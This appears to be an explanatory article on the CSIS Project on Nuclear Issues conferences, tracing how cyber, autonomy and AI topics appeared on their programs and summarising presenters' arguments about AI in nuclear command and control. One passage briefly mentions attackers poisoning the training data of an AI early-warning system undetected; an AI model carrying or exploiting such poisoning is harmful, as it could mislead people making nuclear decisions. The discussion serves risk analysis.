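# The CSIS Project on Nuclear Issues conferences and their treatment of AI, cyber and other emerging technology

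## What are the PONI conferences, and how does a young researcher come to present at Strategic Command?

The Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI) is a program of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It runs a yearly series of conferences where students, junior officers, laboratory scientists and policy analysts present their research on nuclear weapons. Each series normally ends in Nebraska, where a few selected presenters speak at the headquarters of U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for American nuclear forces.

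CSIS dates from 1962 and describes itself, in CSIS's *Nuclear Policy News* (2026), as bipartisan and nonprofit. It set up PONI in 2003 "to develop the next generation of policy, technical ...", in the words of CSIS (2025). Those three groups mostly work apart: the people who design warheads, the people who would launch them and the people who write policy about them have different employers and often different clearances. PONI also runs workshops for a yearly class of "nuclear scholars", a group for specialists five to fifteen years into their careers, and training for future arms control negotiators, all of which CSIS's *About the Project on Nuclear Issues* describes. The conferences are nearly as old as PONI itself. (An organizer's notice on GovEvents' *2012 PONI Fall Conference at CSIS* (2012) calls 2012 the ninth year, which implies a start in 2004, while CSIS's *2014 Winter Conference*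 (2014) puts it at 2003.)

STRATCOM has its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base, just outside Omaha. Its job is to deter attacks on the United States and its allies and, if the president orders it, to fight with nuclear-armed submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. An audience at Offutt therefore includes people who plan for nuclear war, and doctoral students don't usually get to present to them.

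Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a term that comes up throughout the conferences, means the sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack and carry a president's orders to the forces. Satellites and radars detect a launch, officers judge whether it is real, the president confers and decides, and an order goes out to crews. This may have to happen within minutes, and the links have to keep working while someone is trying to destroy them.

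Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Some writers broaden the term to include having little incentive to enter an arms race, and use "crisis stability" when they mean only first use during a crisis. If one side fears that a first strike would destroy its missiles or cut its command links, it has a reason to fire early. The other side knows this, so it has a reason to fire even earlier. A new sensor or a new way of breaking into a network can therefore make war more likely, even if both governments would much prefer peace.

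### The yearly cycle

PONI chooses a theme for each conference, such as deterrence or arms control, and calls for proposals. It tries to announce themes four months ahead, according to CSIS's *Conference Series*. Applicants send a CV and a form that describes their research and method and lists a reference. The guide for applicants, CSIS's *PONI Conference Series Application and Research Agenda* (2021), is for undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and fellows, and suggests six areas of research. The first is "Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Risk", which includes the question of how new technologies would change the timelines of a crisis. The others are escalation, regional dangers, arms control, law and ethics, and proliferation.

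In practice, the series also draws working professionals. CSIS's *2009 Capstone Conference* (2009) lists among the speakers at the December 2009 capstone an analyst from the New York police, an engineer from the Energy Department and an Air Force lieutenant who worked on intercontinental missiles.

Once a talk is accepted, PONI's staff go through the draft slides with the presenter and cut the research down to about ten minutes, with a limit of fifteen. They ask presenters to stay for the whole event and not to reuse an old talk. The 2021 guide gives twelve talks per conference, spread over two days with a group exercise and tours of the host site. PONI pays for the presenters' travel. Everything has to be unclassified. The tours may be a bigger draw than they sound, since students could not otherwise enter most of the sites.

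Each series has three of these regional conferences. PONI then picks what CSIS's *Capstone Conference* (2023) calls "the strongest presenters" for a fourth, the capstone. CSIS gives no criteria for the choice in its descriptions of the series, so it is hard to say how much the quality of the research, the delivery or the fit with a panel counts.

The 2022 series, for example, opened at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico on September 7 and 8, 2022, then moved to CSIS in Washington on October 25 and a hotel in Honolulu on February 14, 2023. The capstone followed at Offutt on June 15, 2023. CSIS's agenda for that day, *PONI Capstone Conference* (2023), lists ten presenters on three panels, which covered adversaries' thinking, alliances and strategic stability. One of the moderators was a deterrence analyst at STRATCOM. If the series kept to twelve talks per regional conference, about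 36 people were candidates for the ten capstone places.

Half of the "2022" series thus took place in 2023, because the regional conferences now run from summer into winter and PONI cannot choose capstone presenters from them until all three are over. Earlier series started sooner. The 2012 series began in the spring, and the 2009 capstone took place that December. CSIS also labels the capstones inconsistently. The "PONI 2020 Capstone Conference" met in May 2021 and takes its name from the series, while the "PONI 2024 Capstone Conference" closed the 2023 series and takes its name from the year it met, in May 2024. The event's date is therefore a better guide than its title for dating a trend from the agendas.

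Visitors need the base's approval to enter, and registration closes weeks ahead. Not every capstone takes place on the base. In April 2019 flooding at Offutt moved the conference to a Marriott in nearby Bellevue, as CSIS's *PONI Capstone Conference* records, and the pandemic moved the May 2021 one online.

### The senior speakers

The commander of STRATCOM has often been listed as a speaker. CSIS's *Capstone Conference Draft Agenda* (2017) has General John Hyten giving the dinner address. CSIS's *PONI 2020 Capstone Conference* (2021) names Admiral Charles Richard as the keynote speaker, and CSIS's *Capstone Conference* (2022) names him again a year later, this time with Mara Karlin, the assistant secretary of defense for strategy, plans and capabilities. A deputy took the slot in 2018 and 2019, first Richard, then a vice admiral, and the next year Vice Admiral David Kriete. Rear Admiral Anthony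 Carullo, the command's director for plans and policy, took it in 2023.

Frank Rose appears twice, in different roles. CSIS's *PONI 2018 Capstone Conference* (2018) describes him as a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. By 2023 he was the second-ranking official of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads.

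Less information is available after that. CSIS's *PONI 2024 Capstone Conference* (2024) lists no keynote speaker and gives the agenda as "forthcoming". CSIS's schedule still lists the capstone that should have closed the 2024 series as "TBD", and CSIS seems to have published neither a page nor a speaker's name for any capstone in 2025 or 2026.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's spokesman announced that it would vet every event to which outsiders invite defense officials, according to Bertuca's *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (2025), which lists CSIS among the think tanks that host such events. Within days the Pentagon had suspended participation in all think-tank events, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025). In February 2026 the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, cancelled 93 fellowships for senior officers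 at 22 institutions. Four of them were at CSIS, according to the list attached to its *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026).

But the timing doesn't fit 2025 well. Every capstone from 2017 to 2024 with a published agenda or announcement fell between March and June, so a 2025 capstone on the same schedule would have come before the July suspension. The policy is a plausible reason for the lack of a 2026 capstone, but CSIS has given no public explanation that would confirm this.

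The regional conferences, at least, have continued. The latest met at CSIS on November 17, 2026, with CSIS's president, John Hamre, as keynote speaker and Chris King, a United Nations disarmament official, speaking after lunch. The speakers and moderators whose employers appear in CSIS's *PONI 2026 Fall Conference* (2026) include an NNSA official and a former Defense Department official, but nobody who currently works for the Pentagon.

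### What became of two presenters

Heather Williams got a slot on the 2009 capstone while she was a research associate at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the government. Her subject was North Korea's nuclear test and the prospects for the treaty banning such tests. She went on to a doctorate and a teaching post at King's College London, then a fellowship at MIT. She now directs PONI and gave the welcoming remarks at the November 2026 conference.

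Pranay Vaddi was on the arms control panel of the April 2019 capstone, with his title still "to be determined" in the draft agenda. PONI hosted him again on January 18, 2024. In its announcement, CSIS described him as an adviser to President Biden and senior director for arms control and nonproliferation at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy.

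Both of these people took part in PONI early on and later held real responsibility for nuclear policy, so they may have carried ideas from its panels into that work. Their careers do not show that the conferences help presenters advance. PONI picks people who already look promising, some of whom would have risen anyway, and looking for successes tends to turn up examples like these two. Nobody seems to have published what became of the other presenters.

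### Off the record

CSIS asks participants to treat all comments at PONI conferences as off the record in order to "foster candid exchanges". The talks are unclassified, so the rule protects the speakers more than it protects secrets. A young officer who doubts his own service's plans, or a laboratory scientist with an awkward finding, can speak more freely if no reporter will print what they say, and so can an admiral who gets a blunt question from a student.

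Outsiders can learn from an agenda who was due to speak and on what, but not whether the talk took place as planned, what the presenter concluded, whether the STRATCOM staff objected or whether anybody changed their mind. PONI posted slides from some of the June 2023 talks, which helps, but slides leave out the discussion. This is a serious gap because the audience makes the capstone unusual and is the main basis for the program's claim to matter.

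CSIS used a different phrase, "not for attribution", for the 2024 capstone and the November 2026 conference. That rule is usually looser, since listeners may repeat a point if they don't say who made it. CSIS's general description of the series still uses the older wording, so CSIS may have changed its policy or only its wording.

One published transcript comes close to a capstone keynote. In 2020 Admiral Richard recorded a video for what he called PONI's "fall conference". Rebecca Hersman, then PONI's director, explains in CSIS's *Online Event* that this was actually the 2020 edition of a large, on-the-record public event, which PONI had held for several years separately from its series for young researchers. The pandemic had moved it online. Its theme was the overlap between nuclear weapons and other fields of defense. Hersman said PONI chose it because the nuclear community had grown used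 to working in a silo, and "some might say we live in an echo chamber."

Most of Richard's speech was about Russia, China and the need to replace old submarines, bombers and missiles. On technology, he spoke mainly about NC3. Much of the system still relied on 1970s designs, he said, calling it a patchwork that "works quite well, but it needs to be updated." The secretary of defense had put STRATCOM's commander in charge of the whole NC3 enterprise in 2018, and Richard wanted the next version to withstand physical, electromagnetic and cyber attack. He also wanted to combine sensors in space with radars on the ground. He welcomed the event's discussions of "NC3, sensing and automation" but did not mention artificial intelligence by name, although the second day had a panel on it.

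The transcript is incomplete evidence of what happens at a capstone, because Richard was not there to take questions. He regretted this, since he considered the discussion afterwards one of the real values of such conferences. The off-the-record rule keeps that discussion private at Offutt.

### Who pays

The capstone of April 2019 had four sponsors: the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction; its parent, the Defense Department; Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles; and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Northrop Grumman also paid for the public event of 2020. By May 2024 the sponsors were the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the NNSA and the national nuclear laboratories, and for November 2026 only the NNSA and the laboratories remained.

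Several of these sponsors have also had other roles at the conferences. Global Strike Command's director of operations was the lunch speaker in 2017, and the laboratories have hosted most of the summer conferences. At the 2020 event, which Northrop Grumman helped fund, Richard urged that the new bomber and the new land-based missile, both of which the company builds, stay on schedule. He had been telling Congress much the same thing, so there is no reason to think the funding prompted his remarks.

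In its report on the Pentagon's withdrawal in July 2025, Fox News wrote that foreign governments or defense contractors often fund think tanks' security events and use them "to push a message or a product they sell to key officials". CSIS says in *Report Launch* (2025) that its research is "nonpartisan and nonproprietary", that it takes no specific policy positions, and that the views in its publications belong to their authors alone.

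The two statements are mostly about different things: the criticism concerns events and access, while CSIS's assurance concerns research and opinions. An institution can let every author write freely and still depend on sponsors for the room, the travel money and the senior guests. But the Fox News remark is a generalization about a whole class of events, and it doesn't mention PONI's young presenters, who have no product to sell.

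The programs offer a little evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that PONI chooses talks to please the nuclear weapons establishment. The 2009 capstone included a talk called "Is It Time to Denuclearize the Department of Energy?" Sponsors could still influence which subjects applicants think are worth proposing, but the programs wouldn't show this. PONI could partly answer the question by publishing how it chooses its themes and capstone presenters, and whether sponsors have any say in either.

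## How did cyber, autonomy and AI get onto the program?

Most of the new technology on the program of the December 2009 capstone was for catching terrorists with radioactive material. CSIS listed 20 talks in five sessions, and no title mentioned cyber operations or AI. The session on new methods covered a national network of radiation detectors, the New York police's radiation operations, forensic work to trace an attack to its source, and the use of unmanned aircraft in the response to an attack. The talk on unmanned aircraft, by Energy Department engineer Daniel Dalton, was the closest the program came to autonomy, though drones of that period usually had a human pilot on the ground.

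Five years later little had changed. One of the six panels at the December 2014 winter conference was on "technical developments", but one of its three talks was about maintaining a bomb and another was about the smallest stockpile the United States could get by with. In the third, Abel Olguin of Sandia National Laboratories was due to propose criteria for using hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way to a target. CSIS also listed a talk by Royal Elmore on simulating the spread of nuclear weapons, with computers as a research tool rather than part of the weapons.

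### Cyber came first

Cyber was on the program by September 2015, when the fall conference met at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state. David McKinnon's "Nuclear Security Requires Cyber Security" is the only cyber title in CSIS's *2015 PONI Fall Conference Agenda* (2015). McKinnon worked at the laboratory and helped electric utilities secure their networks. PONI put him on a panel about insider threats, alongside a talk on radiological sabotage, and nothing in his title suggests NC3, so he probably spoke about protecting nuclear sites and materials.

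Seven months later, one of the four panels at the April 2016 capstone covered cyber and space. CSIS's *PONI 2016 Capstone Conference* (2016) lists the panel's three talks. Taylor Brooks presented "Cyber Threat: Global Norms and the Modernization Paradox". Alexandra Van Dine spoke about Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010; her title called it the wake-up call it should have been. Becca Arbacher, a Columbia undergraduate who had spoken in Washington state about norms for nuclear weapons and for space, now titled her talk "Norm Development in New Domains". Cyber may also have come up at one of the capstones PONI held between 2010 and 2015, so it reached Offutt by April 2016 at the latest.

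At the March 2017 capstone, the cyber talk, Patrick Cirenza's "The Fallacy of the Nuclear–Cyber Deterrence Comparison", was on the opening panel about nuclear policy, not the panel called "Implications of New Technologies". The three talks on that panel dealt with checking warheads under a treaty, modeling nuclear catastrophes for insurers, and the nuclear test ban. Two analysts also spoke on "emerging threats" to nuclear weapons systems, which could have included cyber attacks, but the talk's title doesn't list the threats.

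Cyber then dropped off the program again for at least one conference. In October 2017 PONI met at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and the three panels in CSIS's *2017 PONI Fall Conference Draft Agenda* (2017) were about Asian arsenals, nonproliferation and deterrence. Neither cyber nor AI appears in any of the 11 titles.

At the next capstone, in April 2018, two of the 15 talks concerned new technology, each the only such talk on its panel. Jared Dunnmon, a doctoral student at Stanford, was to speak on nuclear command and control and "Maintaining Surety in Outer Space and Cyberspace". (Surety is the engineers' word for confidence that a weapon will work when ordered and never otherwise.) CSIS's draft put him on a panel about priorities in nuclear strategy. Rachel Wiener of the NNSA spoke on what hypersonic weapons mean for deterrence, and the draft put her on a panel about Asia. Dunnmon's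 title tied cyber to nuclear command and control, which brought cyber closer to STRATCOM's own work than McKinnon's title had.

### Technology gets its own panel

CSIS's *PONI 2018 Summer Conference* (2018) announced talks on nuclear strategies, arms control, proliferation and deterrence for July 2018. PONI announced almost the same topics for its October conference at the Air Force Academy in Colorado, but added "emerging technology". That conference opened with a panel called "Emerging Technology and Strategic Stability", the first of three.

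CSIS's *PONI 2018 Fall Conference* (2018) lists four talks on emerging technology. Erin Connolly spoke on strategic stability during what she called the fourth revolution, Brian Radzinsky on the disruption of command and control, and Meyer Thalheimer on whether new technology could expose submarines. Jennifer Rogers, a senior system architect at Northrop Grumman, gave the fourth, "Increasing Autonomy in the Operation and Maintenance of ICBMs". It's the earliest title on these programs to connect autonomy with nuclear forces themselves, and Northrop Grumman was one of the next capstone's sponsors. The title covers maintenance as well as operation, and software that schedules repairs raises much smaller questions than software that handles a launch order.

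According to CSIS's agenda, the December 2018 winter conference had no technology panel and no talk titles about AI. Kayla Matteucci, then a junior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, spoke about civil society and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Four months later she was on the capstone program with "Cyber Threats to Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications". Radzinsky also changed his topic, to Russian and Chinese thinking about information warfare and the future of NC3. Several other presenters, including Cameron Trainer and Yashar Parsie, kept the titles they had used at the regional conferences. So presenters could earn a place at the capstone with one talk and give another there, and either PONI or the presenters changed at least one slot from disarmament to cyber.

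Matteucci and Radzinsky gave two of the four talks on the technology panel, one of three panels at the April 2019 capstone. The other two, according to CSIS's agenda, were on anti-satellite weapons and US-Chinese stability, and on Britain's purchase of Trident missiles from the United States between 1977 and 1982.

### The first AI titles

The earliest title to mention machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) is from July 9, 2019, at Sandia. Lesley Kucharski and Alexa Wehsener of Technology for Global Security, a small research group, were due to present "21st Century Machine Learning and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication". This was five months before the better-known pair of AI talks at the winter conference. There may have been an earlier AI talk in December 2017 or July 2018.

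PONI put Kucharski and Wehsener on a panel called "To Infinity and Beyond: Nuclear Threats in Space", after talks on space weapons. CSIS's *PONI 2019 Summer Conference* (2019) lists the other new-technology talks under the strategic stability panel. One was on quantum technologies and another was on a framework for judging how new technologies affect deterrence. The second day included a wargame about cyber operations, one of the few items on any of these programs that outsiders have confirmed. Sandia Lab News' *Project on Nuclear Issues conference held at Sandia* (2019) reported that the game took place, and the European Leadership Network (2019), a think tank with a fellow among the speakers, described it as an exercise on cyber operations and international stability.

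Both of the remaining regional conferences that year opened with technology. At the October conference at Kings Bay, a submarine base in Georgia, four of the ten talks were on a panel called "The Impact of New Technology". CSIS's *PONI 2019 Fall Conference* (2019) lists Sylvia Mishra on underwater drones, Kaitlyn Johnson on counterspace weapons, Garrett Hinck on cyber risks to missile defense in Northeast Asia, and Cyrus Jabbari on microfluidic devices, which handle tiny amounts of liquid. None of the titles mentions AI, though underwater drones generally need some autonomy because radio waves barely travel through seawater.

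The winter conference in December 2019 then had two AI talks on its first panel, "Brave New World – Emerging Technologies and Strategic Goals". James Johnson, a postdoctoral fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, spoke more broadly about what AI means for strategic stability and for "Nuclear Security, Deterrence, and Escalation in Future Warfare". Marshall Foster, a cadet at the Air Force Academy, spoke on "Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Crisis Stability". The panel, listed in CSIS's *PONI 2019 Winter Conference* (2019), also included a talk on hypersonic weapons and one by Matthew Keskula and Lindsay Rand on whether the rules for handling nuclear material hold lessons for technologies with both civilian and military uses.

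These talks, from the first year in which AI was on the regional programs, were candidates for the April 2020 capstone. CSIS postponed the capstone because of the pandemic and promised a new date, but it seems never to have published a program for a replacement, so the meeting may never have taken place.

One of the three panels at the virtual fall conference in October 2020 was on technology. Lauren Kahn of the University of Pennsylvania was due to speak on "Emerging Technologies, Accidents, and Nuclear Risk", and Willa Nathan on what uncrewed surface and underwater vessels mean for the security of nuclear submarines. CSIS's *2020 PONI Virtual Fall Conference Agenda* (2020) also lists two other talks on the panel, one on nuclear testing and one on advanced manufacturing in the weapons complex.

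Two of the three panels at the May 2021 capstone were about technology, the largest share at any capstone in the table below. One covered emerging technology in general. The other, "Deep Dive into Hypersonic Missiles and AI", had four presenters, from Lockheed Martin, King's College London, the Energy Department and MIT. Its moderator was James Johnson, who had been a presenter in December 2019 and was by then an assistant professor in Dublin.

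CSIS listed the presenters' names but not the titles of their talks, so there could have been anywhere from one to four talks on AI. The general panel's topics are also unclear. It included Kahn and Kathryn Dura, the Navy analyst who had spoken on manufacturing the previous October and may have spoken on it again.

The table classifies panels by name and talks by title. For May 2021, it counts every presenter on the two technology panels, which may overstate that year's total.

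| Capstone | Panels on technology | Talks on emerging technology | Subjects involving cyber, autonomy or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 20 | Unmanned aircraft in the response to an attack |
| April 2016 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 | Cyber norms; Stuxnet |
| March 2017 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 13 | Nuclear and cyber deterrence |
| April 2018 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 15 | NC3 in space and cyberspace |
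| April 2019 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 12 | Cyber threats to NC3; information warfare and NC3 |
| April 2020 | Postponed | Postponed | Postponed |
| May 2021 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 11 | A panel on hypersonic missiles and AI |
| May 2022 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 12 | Autonomous nuclear weapons; nuclear cyberdefense |
| June 2023 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 10 | None |
| May 2024 | No public program | No public program | Unknown |

Each capstone has 10 to 20 talks, so two or three selections can considerably change the share on these topics. The drop from three such talks in 2016 to one in 2017 could easily be chance. The seven in 2021 are harder to attribute to chance, even if one or two were mainly about factories.

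### After 2021

The share fell immediately. Three of the four talks on the May 2022 capstone's "Nuclear Materials and Technology" panel were about tritium production, reactor cooling and the vulnerability of submarines in the Arctic. The fourth was "Nuclear Cyberdefense in Practice: Creating Deterrence as far as Deterrence Can be Created", by Gabriel Kelvin and Jacob Sebastian. Joshua West's "Autonomous Nuclear Weapons Systems: Ethics, International Law and Future Stability" was on the arms control panel, listed in CSIS's program between a talk on a method for verifying warheads and a survey of China's nuclear buildup.

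By June 2023 the capstone had no technology panel. The title closest to the subject was probably Elliot Ji's, on "entanglement" in China's armed forces, meaning the mixing of nuclear and conventional weapons so that an attack on one threatens the other. Entanglement matters to anyone worried about cyber attacks on command systems, but CSIS's agenda doesn't indicate that Ji discussed such attacks.

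Six months later PONI devoted an entire conference to technology. The fall meeting on December 5, 2023 was to "explore the impact of emerging technologies on nuclear security", according to *Project on Nuclear Issues 2023 Fall Conference* (2023), a notice on Harvard's Russia Matters website. The May 2024 capstone drew its presenters from that year's series, so it was a likely place for AI talks to reach STRATCOM. CSIS's *2024 Capstone Conference* (2024) and another version of the page on CSIS's main site both still say an agenda will follow. Both list deterrence, nonproliferation, counterproliferation and arms control as topics and leave out technology, but this is weak evidence about the talks because the wording could fit almost any PONI event.

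The themes of the other 2024 conferences were the nuclear lessons of the war in Ukraine in February and the challenge of two nuclear peers, Russia and China, at Stanford in September, according to CSIS's list of events. The July conference, at Los Alamos, was on deterrence. CSIS's *2024 Summer Conference* (2024) named "emerging and disruptive technologies" as one of seven topics, and two of the 12 talks fit it. One was on hypersonic weapons. The other, given 20 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, was Catherine Appleby's "AI in the Loop: Strategic Decision Making with a Large Language Model", the only title on any of these programs to mention the kind of system behind chatbots.

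The virtual winter conference of February 2025 was about alliances. None of the 12 titles in CSIS's *PONI 2025 Virtual Winter Conference* (2025) mentions AI or cyber. The closest is Vhaire Gudgeon's, on the British deterrent and "ocean transparency", the possibility that better sensors and data processing will make submarines easier to find.

After that, the public record nearly stops. The older PONI site's list of events ends on April 25, 2025. Besides the two missing capstones, CSIS appears to have published no program for a summer or fall conference in 2025 or a summer conference in 2026. PONI may have held some of these meetings without any public record. The agendas therefore can't show how young nuclear specialists treated AI during most of those two years.

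CSIS's agenda for November 17, 2026 lists eight research talks, none with AI or cyber in the title. Laura Luca's "Manufacturing the Race: Strategic Rhetoric and the Construction of Emerging Military Technology Competition" is about how people talk about such technology. The other talks cover subjects such as Saudi Arabia's nuclear ambitions, South Korean legislators' views on nuclear weapons, crisis hotlines and uranium enrichment.

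### Why the program changed

CSIS has never explained the rise or the fall, so any account of the causes is an inference from the programs and announcements.

PONI's choice of themes probably explains much of how these topics got onto the program, since the panels matched the announcements. Technology appeared in both the announcement and the panels for October 2018, and in neither for that December. The capstone announcements from April 2019 to May 2022 regularly included the phrase "technology and capabilities", and each capstone that met in those years had a panel with technology in its name. For June 2023, CSIS announced three themes, none of them technology, and each had a panel. But staff could also have put the program together from the talks on offer and then written the announcements to describe it.

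What PONI sent to applicants is better evidence of steering. CSIS's *Call for Presentations* (2016) said that talks would focus on the topics in its own research agenda, while leaving room for others, and the 2021 guide put emerging technology first. PONI's staff were also studying emerging technology. The exercise at the fall 2017 conference was about a crisis in the Baltic, and the one that winter was a mock trial on nuclear terrorism, according to CSIS's *PONI 2017 Winter Conference* (2017). In October 2018 the exercise was about technology that improves "situational awareness", the ability to see what an opponent is doing. A year later the Kings Bay exercise covered the same subject, as one of a series that PONI was running because it had so little data on it. The number of technology panels grew during this period.

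Themes don't explain every AI talk, because some were on panels about other subjects. Kucharski and Wehsener were on the space panel, West on the arms control panel and Appleby on one about gaps in deterrence. PONI would presumably have grouped these talks if it had sought them out, so it seems more likely that applicants proposed them and the staff found room. Some presenters were clearly moving toward technology, either on their own or on advice. Connolly spoke about radioactive material in hospitals at the April 2018 capstone, six months before her talk on the fourth revolution, and Mishra went from the Indian Ocean's nuclear politics in 2017 to underwater drones in 2019. PONI could settle how much the applicants mattered by publishing the subjects of all the proposals it receives, including those it rejects.

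The host may also affect which topics appear. When cyber appeared in September 2015, seven of the eight presenters on the first day's panels, including McKinnon, worked for the laboratory hosting the conference. There might have been no cyber talk if the conference had been held elsewhere that fall. A talk on underwater drones also suits a submarine base, although Thalheimer's talk at the Air Force Academy was about threats to submarines.

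The conferences have taken up outside events late, if at all. Van Dine's talk on Stuxnet came more than five years after the worm was discovered. The conference on Ukraine met two years after Russia's full-scale invasion, and the one on emerging technology met a year after ChatGPT's release. CSIS did connect the theme of the November 2026 conference to events, citing the expiration of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and the failure of that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That program has room for only eight talks, so its focus on collapsing treaties leaves little space for AI.

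PONI's interest in AI may also have moved to other formats. On January 24, 2025, less than three weeks before the winter conference on alliances, PONI held a public debate on whether to integrate AI into NC3.

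## What have the presenters argued, and what did the wargames find?

The talks are not public, so the best guide to a presenter's argument is usually that person's published work. PONI posted slides from its July 2023 conference at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to CSIS's *2023 Summer Conference* (2023), but slides tend to give conclusions without the reasoning. An article gives the reasoning but may include points the presenter never made at the conference.

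### When advice becomes the decision

James Johnson, who gave one of the two AI talks in December 2019, set out his case in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020). He starts from the broad agreement among nuclear-armed states that no machine should have the authority to launch. He expects people to keep making these decisions for the foreseeable future, partly because machine-learning systems need huge numbers of examples, and engineers would have to train a nuclear early-warning system almost entirely on simulated ones.

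AI therefore has a "support" role. It sorts satellite images, flags possible launches, predicts an enemy's next move and suggests plans. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to pursue such tools to speed up decisions. Johnson thinks the distinction between supporting a decision and making one is unlikely to last, mainly for psychological reasons. People are slow to trust a new machine, but they trust it more as it proves reliable, and they may keep trusting it when evidence suggests it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. Army investigators found that it played a part when Patriot air defense crews fired on friendly aircraft in the Iraq war in 2003. The usual safeguard, a "human in the loop" who has to approve what the machine proposes, doesn't reliably help, because people who share a task with a machine tend to put in less effort, much as they do in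 a group.

A nuclear crisis would leave little time to resist this. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command have less than three minutes to judge whether a first warning is real. If software has assembled the picture and ranked the options, the president still decides, but the software has largely shaped the decision. Johnson also doubts that software can read intentions. A government may put its forces on alert to show resolve while it looks for a way to back down, and a program built to pursue fixed goals could detect the alert but miss the government's wish to back down. A leader who trusts the program's predictions may also take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

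Johnson's best evidence may be in a footnote about VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn the country's leaders of an American first strike. VRYAN didn't use modern AI and had no authority to launch weapons, but the data that went into it were often biased, and its results fed the Kremlin's fear that Washington was seeking the ability to strike first.

His account of false information depends even less on the machine. He imagines a crisis between two nuclear states, A and B. Terrorists or another third party plant fake satellite images on a public platform, showing A's mobile missile launchers on the move. B can't tell whether the images are real, its public demands a response, and it escalates, believing it is the target of an attack. AI makes such forgeries convincing and easy to produce. It could also help hackers "poison" the data that a warning system learns from, without the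 system or its operator detecting it. Attempts to spread false information are plausible, since in 2017 somebody sent fake alerts ordering American personnel to leave South Korea.

The psychology is well supported, but the evidence comes from experiments and from air defense, not from officers on nuclear duty. Johnson reports that people taught about automation bias made fewer errors of certain kinds. The scenario involving A and B is weaker, because B has to act on public images without confirming them through its own satellites and radars, and Johnson concedes that a private assurance from A might end the crisis. The scenario is most plausible for states with few sensors of their own, and Johnson includes North Korea, Pakistan and India in this group.

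### The case that AI helps

Johnson also lists many of the opposing arguments. AI could help defend NC3 against hacking and jamming, improve the flow of information, and take over repetitive work in which tired people make mistakes. It might also give commanders more time in a crisis, a possibility he thinks strategists have overlooked.

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, PONI's current director, argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, cite the article for the view that new technology can encourage deterrence and restraint. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) gives examples of more routine benefits, in operational planning and predictive maintenance (forecasting which parts will fail), but still calls for people to keep meaningful control over nuclear decisions.

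The optimists and the pessimists both expect AI to enter nuclear command in some form. They disagree more about what leaders would do with better information. If software can show within one minute that a warning is false, the president gains time. But if both governments come to expect faster decisions, they may lose that extra time. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, also points out that a country could become less confident that it can retaliate if an adversary's AI could reliably find its submerged missile submarines. This would be true even if the country kept AI out of its own command system.

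### Accidents, and whether anyone can prove a system safe

Lauren Kahn's talk in October 2020 was about accidents, and she has continued to work on that theme. In 2022 she published "Mending the 'Broken Arrow'", named after the military's term for an accident with a nuclear weapon. It covers confidence-building measures (steps that rivals take to reassure each other) for AI and nuclear weapons. In 2024 she and two coauthors published a paper on automation bias subtitled "The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop", so she seems to share Johnson's doubts about relying on a human supervisor.

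Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student in robotics at MIT, cites both works in his chapter of PONI's collection *On the Horizon*, by Ahmed, Badu and colleagues (2025), and thanks Kahn for comments on his draft. That year's nuclear scholars, whose program is separate from the conferences, wrote the collection. Three of its 20 chapters are about AI, which is useful because the conference agendas for 2025 are mostly missing.

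Fishberg argues that testing can't be enough to justify trusting AI in NC3, and uses self-driving cars to show why. In his example, human drivers have roughly one death per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is 1,000 times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years, and engineers would have to start again if they changed the software.

The requirement is even higher, because a car that kills someone once in a billion hours on average has a 37 percent chance (1/e) of getting through a billion-hour test without a death. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence would need about three billion hours with no deaths. They can at least collect data on ordinary roads, but nobody can collect comparable data on nuclear attacks.

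His alternative is formal verification. Engineers write a mathematical model of the system and a list of requirements, then prove that the modeled system always meets them. He compares this to certifying a bridge. Engineers calculate from the known properties of steel and concrete that it will carry, say, a hundred 80,000-pound trucks, rather than loading it with trucks until it collapses. If they later replace a sensor in a verified system, they only have to check that the new one meets the proof's assumptions. The weakness is the model, since a proof doesn't cover an earthquake that nobody put into the requirements.

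Fishberg then divides the possible uses of AI in NC3 into six levels, on the pattern of the car industry's scale for self-driving.

| Level | What the software does | Main safety issue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Conventional signal processing, used in launch detection since the early Cold War | Well understood, with established safety practices |
| 1 | Neural networks look for complex patterns in sensor data | Engineers can prove some properties, if the model and requirements are right |
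| 2 | Summarizes information for analysts | Analysts get a distorted picture |
| 3 | Recommends actions, using information that people supply | Operators lean toward the software's plan |
| 4 | Gathers the information itself and recommends actions for a person to approve | The person becomes a rubber stamp |
| 5 | Runs the whole process, including the launch | Any unexpected behavior could start a nuclear war |

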